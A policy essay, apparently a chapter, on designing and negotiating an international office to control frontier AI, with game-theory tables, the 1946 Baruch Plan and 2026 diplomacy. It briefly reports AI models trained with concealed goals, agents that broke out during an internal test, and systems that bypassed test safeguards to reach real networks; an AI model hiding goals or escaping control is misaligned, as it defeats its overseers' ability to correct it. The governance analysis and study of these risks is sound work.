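The simplest safeguard is to ban the office from developing AI, because officials cannot misuse a model they do not have. The ban would also have to cover models the office seizes. The office could encrypt these and divide the key among several courts, so that no official could run one alone. The office would still need some AI to search satellite images and shipping records. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for secret loyalties built in by one developer to spread through the whole office. None of these measures would prevent a powerful member from winning an exemption for its own laboratories.

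Divided command would make a coup harder by requiring more people to take part. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the staff who estimate risks from those who decide how to respond. She would also keep the analysts who track rival countries apart from the people building AGI, because the builders could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify hurrying. A control office would be similarly tempted to exaggerate threats to protect its budget, so its analysts should not report to the person who orders the raids. Dividing command would achieve little if the same government had chosen the head of every part.

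Hastings-Woodhouse would give a civilian board of technical experts binding authority over the project and require a supermajority for the board's most important decisions. To limit the concentration of power, the board would judge only whether a system was technically safe and leave strategy to others, although she concedes that the line between the two is not always clear. Her safeguards are better suited to preventing accidents than tyranny, because she treats the wider danger of concentrated power as beyond the scope of her paper.

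Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff immediately halt a training run, with longer halts needing approval from increasingly senior people. She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this right, and suggests requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour. A control office would face the same problem. If every officer could suspend a raid for an hour, an honest one could stop an illegal search, but a corrupt one could give the people in B's warehouse time to copy the model and send it abroad.

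Letting several states halt the office would protect against capture by one member. Under the proposal for the IOCCR, which would pool most of the world's frontier chips, about 30 per cent of members could switch off AI computing through shared controls. This would work fairly well for a body whose power comes from chips, but to stop detectives and spies, members would have to cut their funding or withdraw their legal authority.

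A right to block individual cases is much riskier. If the office had ten members and three votes could stop an inspection, B would need only two allies to keep inspectors out of its warehouse.

Outside auditors could detect selective enforcement if they saw the cases the office dropped as well as those it pursued. They could also check a log of every search of the office's files on researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends an inspector general with specialist knowledge of AI, because ordinary government auditors probably lack it. Staff could challenge unsafe decisions anonymously through a representative.

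There is some evidence that auditors can find hidden loyalties. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but not see its weights or training data, failed. A control office's auditors would therefore need deep access to any AI the office used, which would also give them more secrets to leak.

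Fixed terms make it harder for a director to stay in power indefinitely, but Bustani's case shows that they do not protect one from a powerful member. A non-renewable term would be better because the director would not need to seek votes for reappointment. The members should also have to prove misconduct to a tribunal before they dismiss a director.

### When the office should have to end

People who benefit from limits on AI may want to keep them after the danger has passed. Officials might want to protect their jobs, and companies might want to keep exemptions that shut out competitors. An agreement therefore needs a rule for relaxing or ending its limits that these people cannot easily manipulate. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none set specific criteria for ending the whole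 treaty. They mainly provide for a single state to leave.

Finke rates several possible conditions partly on how accurately they track the real danger and how easily everyone can verify that they have been met.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers prepare to race as soon as the limits expire |
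| No recent AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants to keep the limits stages an incident |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | A state whose membership is required refuses to join |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Whoever chooses the experts influences their verdict |

The condition that best reflects the danger is also the hardest to verify. Finke therefore recommends that the agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and these would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the member states could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

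The limits lapse unless states vote to keep them, which is a good protection against permanent abuse. An office that had spied on its critics would have to ask those critics' governments for more time. But the same rule could free dangerous projects from the limits if a vote failed because of an unrelated quarrel. One remedy would be to give different powers different expiry dates. The authority to tap phones could lapse every year, while the chip register could last ten years because it is less intrusive and hard to rebuild.

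Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to catch up. Developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the members behind. A short period also lets states quickly leave an abusive office, but it would do the same for a government that wants to build superintelligence.

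### How much caution costs

To illustrate the effect of requiring more people to approve an operation, suppose three independent bodies review proposed raids, and each approves 90 per cent of the justified ones and 30 per cent of the abusive ones.

| Who has to approve | Justified raids that go ahead | Abusive raids that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 90% | 30% |
| Any one of the three | 99.9% | 66% |
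| At least two of the three | 97% | 22% |
| All three | 73% | 3% |

Requiring all three bodies to agree stops almost all the abuse but also blocks more than a quarter of the justified raids. Letting any one of them act alone blocks fewer justified raids but allows more abuse. A majority vote stops more abuse than a single body does and blocks fewer justified raids, so checks do not always make an office less effective. However, checks take time, and the result depends on the bodies being independent. Under majority voting, a government that controlled two of them could approve any raid.

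Better organisation can reduce some of the delay. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a US system for urgent intelligence, created in 1959, that in its first year cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But faster messages do not help officials weigh doubtful evidence. She accepts that her own protocols would delay the development of AGI until safety research improved. Delay is usually safe for a project that builds AI, but if an office is trying to stop someone else's project, delay may let that project finish.

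### Whether power would be safer without an office

Supporters of a control office can reply that unrestrained development also concentrates power. A company or government with a large enough lead could dominate everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about the heads of AI companies as well as officials. The IOCCR's supporters add that competition would push states to replace workers and soldiers with machines. Governments that no longer needed their citizens' labour or taxes would have less reason to listen to them, as already happens in some oil-rich states.

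*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives this reply some support. The experts put the probability of catastrophic harm from centralised power above 10 per cent even if governments and companies took pragmatic steps to reduce the risk. The study also describes how AI could weaken ordinary checks on power, such as strikes, consumer choice and voting. But these findings do not show that a control office would help, since it too would centralise power.

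*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe. Anyone who predicts that concentration will end in catastrophe has to explain how the powerful would do harm and why nobody could correct them. Critics of a control office and critics of the AI companies should both meet this standard.

The size of the gap between the leading developers would be useful evidence on whether a ban makes a monopoly more likely. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. If the gap stays that small, rivals will limit what any one developer can do, and a ban with a single exempt project could create a monopoly that competition would have prevented. If the gap widens as AI takes over more of the research, unrestrained development will look much more likely to end in a monopoly too.

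It would also matter whether courts and legislatures could still overrule the leader. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that a state can restrain a leading company, but it left open who could restrain a state that controlled the best AI.

An office would have to be judged by its conduct. Auditors could compare how often it investigated its most powerful members with how often those members broke the rules. They could also check whether it obeyed rulings against it and gave up powers when they expired. An inspectorate without police or soldiers could begin to build a record of this kind, but its good behaviour would be only limited evidence of how a more powerful office would behave.

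## Whether states would agree to create it

States would have to agree to create a control office before it could build up a record. Each government would want to know whether the others would keep to the limits.

### When cheating pays

Inspections would have to be good enough to make cheating a losing choice on average. Suppose a member state gains G if it trains a forbidden model undetected. If inspectors catch it, which happens with probability p, the project ends and the state loses L through sanctions, a chip embargo or damage to its reputation. The state's expected gain is (1 − p)G and its expected loss is pL. The loss is larger when p is greater than G/(G + L).

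If G is 10 and L is 5, p must exceed 10/15, or two thirds. This threshold depends only on the ratio of G to L, which would vary widely between states. The figures below are invented.

| State | G | L | Detection must be likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| A small country that imports all its chips | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| A great power that can veto most penalties | 10 | 1 | 91% |
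| A state that expects AI to let it dominate the others | 100 | 5 | 95% |

A mediocre inspectorate could therefore restrain a small country but have almost no effect on the great powers, which have the largest AI projects.

The model also assumes that detection ends the project. If a state could finish its AI model after inspectors had exposed it, it would gain 10 and lose 5, so it would benefit from cheating even if detection were certain. This is a good argument for giving somebody the power to stop a project as well as report it.

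States would have to join the office before it could stop them from cheating. The powers that would make their promises believable would also make them reluctant to join. A government would happily join an office that could do nothing to it, but its membership would then be little evidence that it would comply. An office strong enough to deter cheating could also hurt honest members through false alarms or biased enforcement, and they would weigh that risk when deciding whether to join.

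### If states fear the technology itself

In the model so far, a forbidden AI system only benefits the state that has it. Suppose instead that a state thinks its own system has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, which would mean a loss of 100. Building the system in secret is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, so the state would do better to keep to the limit even without inspections. With these values, the same is true whenever the state puts the chance of escape above 1 in 11.

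A state's decision depends on what its rivals are building as well as on its fear of disaster. Suppose that if B builds the system alone, A faces the same 10 per cent chance of disaster and otherwise loses 10 because B dominates it. A's expected result is then −19. If both race, haste raises the chance of disaster to 15 per cent, but each is equally likely to win, so A's possible gain from winning and loss from losing cancel out, and its expected result is −15. The table shows A's results.

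| | B keeps the limit | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 0 | −19 |
| A builds | −1 | −15 |

A would rather keep the limit if B does, but would join a race that B had started. With these numbers, A will keep the limit only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B is keeping it too.

If both governments fear the technology, neither wants to cheat, and inspections would serve mainly to reassure each that the other is complying. An inspectorate with no power to punish could be enough, provided both sides believed its reports, and soldiers would add little. The arrangement would fail if only one government were afraid, because the other would build the technology regardless. The fearful government would then have to choose between racing the other and threatening it.

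### The Baruch Plan

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that rival countries had sometimes cooperated when faced with a powerful new technology, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The most ambitious attempt at such cooperation, over atomic energy in 1946, failed.

In January of that year, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. Only the United States had the bomb. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which the American government published in March, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence.

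International ownership was meant to make cheating easy to recognise. Only the authority would be allowed to run enrichment plants, so anyone else with one would be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alarm the others months before it had a stock of bombs, and they could respond by seizing the plants on theirs.

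President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch kept the idea of ownership but thought it needed penalties. On 14 June he told the commission that punishment should be swift and certain, and that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the roughly nine it had, but only after the system of control was working.

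Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council's veto would stay. The Soviet Union objected that the authority would have a Western majority, which could decide what the Soviet economy could build, and that foreign inspectors would survey Soviet mines and industry while the United States still had its bombs. On 1 July, during the talks, the Americans tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

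At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which vetoed it in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

People still disagree about whether Baruch ruined a plan that might have worked. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original report, thought the argument over the veto was pointless, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. Baruch's demand gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he probably wouldn't have given it up for any plan that left the Americans with the only scientists who knew how to make one. The United States did not trust the Soviet Union enough to disarm first. In the model's terms, each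 side placed little value on the other's promise and a great deal on having its own bomb.

No country has a monopoly on frontier AI, so the leading states could accept limits on more equal terms than the United States and the Soviet Union could have under the Baruch Plan in 1946. But they would again have to settle who would make concessions first. If the United States is ahead, a freeze would preserve its lead, which China would resent, while opening American laboratories to inspectors could give part of that lead away. International ownership would also be harder to arrange, because private companies own most frontier AI projects, whereas governments controlled atomic research in 1946. An international authority would have to buy or seize some of the most valuable firms in the world.

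### The September call

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The published text has 22 names, including two from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. The signatories therefore represent 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of Finland, 2026) also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, but a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries and the Commission. Leaders of other countries can still add their names.

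The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. For the longer term, they ask UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, according to the text published by the President of Finland.

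The institution would have no police, intelligence or military powers. Even its inspection role is unclear, because it could enable verification either by sending inspectors or only by developing methods for states to use on one another. It would convene a meeting about a capability threshold only after a developer had crossed it, whereas a meeting about a compute threshold could take place beforehand. A could raise its suspicions about the warehouse in B at a meeting, and B could deny them.

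Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The United States and China matter most because an institution without them would leave out the leading AI projects.

### The Security Council meeting

As president of the Security Council, France called a meeting about frontier AI on 23 September. This was the council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France argued that the subject falls within the council's responsibility for peace because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. If the council accepted this reasoning, it could in principle order sanctions over an AI project or authorise force.

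The experts and executives who spoke asked for much less. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common tests, notification of serious incidents, and systems for states to verify one another's commitments. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a shared definition of AI incidents and a way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Of these proposals, only verification might require inspectors.

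The executives' position illustrates the coordination problem, since a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do it alone. Altman and Amodei both told the council that their companies would slow down if they saw a threat. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

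The American government rejected the whole approach. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. He had said much the same at a summit in New Delhi in February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The day before the Security Council met, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there, and that he would not hold back something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

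In the model, the US government puts G very high and the chance of disaster low. It may be more worried than it admits, since it ordered Anthropic's most advanced models off the market in June. It will also cooperate on particular dangers. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a senior State Department official saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, and that the United States was talking with its allies about joint responses to certain security threats.

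### China and Russia

China supports global governance, but its proposals fall far short of a control office. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel and developing countries should have a larger say. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for a broadly accepted global framework as soon as possible. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) also reports that he attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology, said every country had the right to choose its own AI products, and invited more states to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. None of these proposals would allow inspections of Chinese data centres. On 31 July, Fu had also stressed openness, open-source cooperation and shared benefits, according to China Daily (2026).

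China risks little by calling for a framework as long as the United States is certain to refuse one. Nobody will know how much verification China would accept until someone makes it a concrete offer.

Russia wants states to decide on controls nationally. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, told the council that keeping AI under human control was the first priority, but that international talks had to be between governments and proceed by consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Consensus would give every participant a veto, which Gromyko had also insisted on keeping. Russia refuses outside control even though another of its diplomats, Dmitry Polyansky, had warned the council a year before Lepkin spoke that an AI race might cause existential risks, according to TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*.

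Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI agency like the IAEA is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he says a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible to verify because the most advanced work may be secret and AI has so many users and uses. This is his own view, not official policy. His claim about verification is reasonable for small projects but too sweeping for the largest ones.

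The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have nevertheless reached what the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow deal on AI incidents. Before President Xi visited Washington in late September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Such a deal suits governments that share a fear of accidents but not much else, because each can tell the other about an escaped AI agent without letting anyone inspect its laboratories.

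The United States and the Soviet Union set an encouraging precedent when they agreed in September 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents and unexplained incidents, and eight months later signed their first limits on long-range missiles. But both agreements came out of talks that began in 1969 with limits as the goal, and the United States has no such goal for AI.

### The Paris Declaration and Guterres's appeal

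On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta. Five of the nine governments had already backed the September call, so at least 24 countries supported one or both texts.

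The companies make the most specific promise, which is to have mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Such mechanisms could have helped in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test, if anyone had understood in time what the agents were doing. The signatories also promise to publish evaluation results in a standard format and to give whistleblowers confidential ways to raise concerns. Developers are to meet safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight.

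The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) becomes more cautious when it turns to international bodies. Its signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. They list verification among their urgent priorities but do not say who would carry it out. The declaration does not require anyone to accept inspections, and it sets no penalty for breaking a promise. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the text lacks teeth. That criticism is fair, although binding rules and penalties would probably have attracted fewer signatories.

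Later in November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a "globally inclusive framework" for AI risks within a year. He argued that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews. Guterres can raise the subject but cannot make any state negotiate. Britain may have a better opportunity in 2027, when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants the group to agree on a single set of global safety standards. Britain has also agreed to work with Norway on international AI governance, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

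None of these official texts proposes an international body that could arrest people, collect secret intelligence or use force. Only researchers and campaigners have proposed such a body.

### Whether delay makes restraint harder

Supporters of early limits, including Barnett and his colleagues at MIRI, argue that the chance to restrain AI is passing. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous project needs, factories ship more unregistered chips, and developers release models that nobody can withdraw.

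If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a developer would need about 58,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed to train it in 50 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence services could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips but would struggle to find one of fewer than 100.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 10,000 chips are enough after | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
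|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.6 years | 3.7 years | 5.8 years |
| Sixfold | 1.0 year | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |

As clusters become harder to find, the penalty for cheating has to rise. If G is 10 and the chance of detection is 70 per cent, a penalty of just over 4 would deter a state. At 30 per cent the penalty must exceed 23, and at 10 per cent it must exceed 90. An agreement that depends on good detection today might later depend on threats that no government would carry out.

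Arms control diplomacy can take more than a decade. The IAEA opened eleven years after Baruch's 1946 speech proposing international control of atomic energy. Negotiators set up a working group on a chemical weapons ban in 1980, and the convention took effect in 1997. If AI talks took as long, then by the time inspectors started work, small clusters might be enough to train the systems they were meant to control.

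However, waiting can also make agreement easier. Four years ago, five delegations mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual debate, while in 2026 it came up in 128 of 194 statements. The signatories of the September call cite AI systems that bypassed test safeguards and entered real networks, which few governments would have worried about in 2023. A more serious incident might persuade governments that are still unconvinced. Monitoring can also improve. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections in 1946, but by 1972 each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so they could limit missiles without letting inspectors in.

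Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan because the first serious one might be too large to learn from. Better monitoring will help only if it improves faster than algorithms do, which nobody can guarantee. The calculation therefore supports taking some measures soon, especially registering chips, because a register started in five years would miss every chip made before then. Registration is cheap, intrudes on few people and would still be useful if the danger turned out to be smaller than MIRI believes.

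The case for rushing into a full treaty is weaker. The same improvements in algorithms will weaken a treaty that limits compute after states have signed it. Anyone who accepts the sixfold row has to explain how the treaty would still work in its fourth year, when 100 chips would be enough. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on algorithms, but states that won't accept inspections are very unlikely to accept that. Negotiators who rush could also repeat Baruch's mistake of demanding the strongest powers first, from the government most likely to refuse them.

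### Several institutions instead of one

The alternative to a single office is to divide the work among several bodies with different members. The Center on International Cooperation already sees AI governance moving on three levels: coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China deal on incidents, and the UN's slower processes for all states. A veto in one would not necessarily stop the others.

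Nuclear control developed in much this way. Besides the IAEA, it relies on a group of supplier countries that coordinate their exports, a Security Council resolution that requires every state to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists, and an informal coalition that intercepts shipments. Argentina and Brazil, rivals that had both run secret nuclear programmes, also set up a small agency of their own in 1991, before either had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this agency, which still operates, each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The two countries were moving from military to civilian rule and wanted better relations, so the agency confirmed their reconciliation more than it caused it. Still, it let them check each other without waiting for a worldwide agreement.

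Several inspectorates might also catch more cheating. If three bodies each had an independent 30 per cent chance of discovering a hidden project, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, which is almost the two thirds needed in the basic case. In practice the bodies would probably share satellite images and informants, so they would often miss the same things. They would help more if they relied on different evidence, for example if one tracked chip sales, another tracked electricity use, and a third took reports from whistleblowers.

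Overlap also causes problems. A company that disliked one body's tests could point to its certificate from another, and a state could join only the organisations that asked the least of it. Poor countries cannot send experts to every meeting. When something went wrong, each body might reasonably assume another was dealing with it. These problems are manageable if the bodies agree on what counts as an incident and share reports, which is roughly what the signatories in Paris promised to work on.

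A coalition could also impose some penalties without the UN, such as the chip embargo in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. L would then be high for a country like B if it imports its chips, even though no international body could punish it. But the United States would have to take part, because American companies design most of the chips. Its government rejects global governance but already uses export controls against China, so it might accept such an arrangement if only other countries were inspected. Those countries would have little reason to agree unless inspectors could also visit American data centres.
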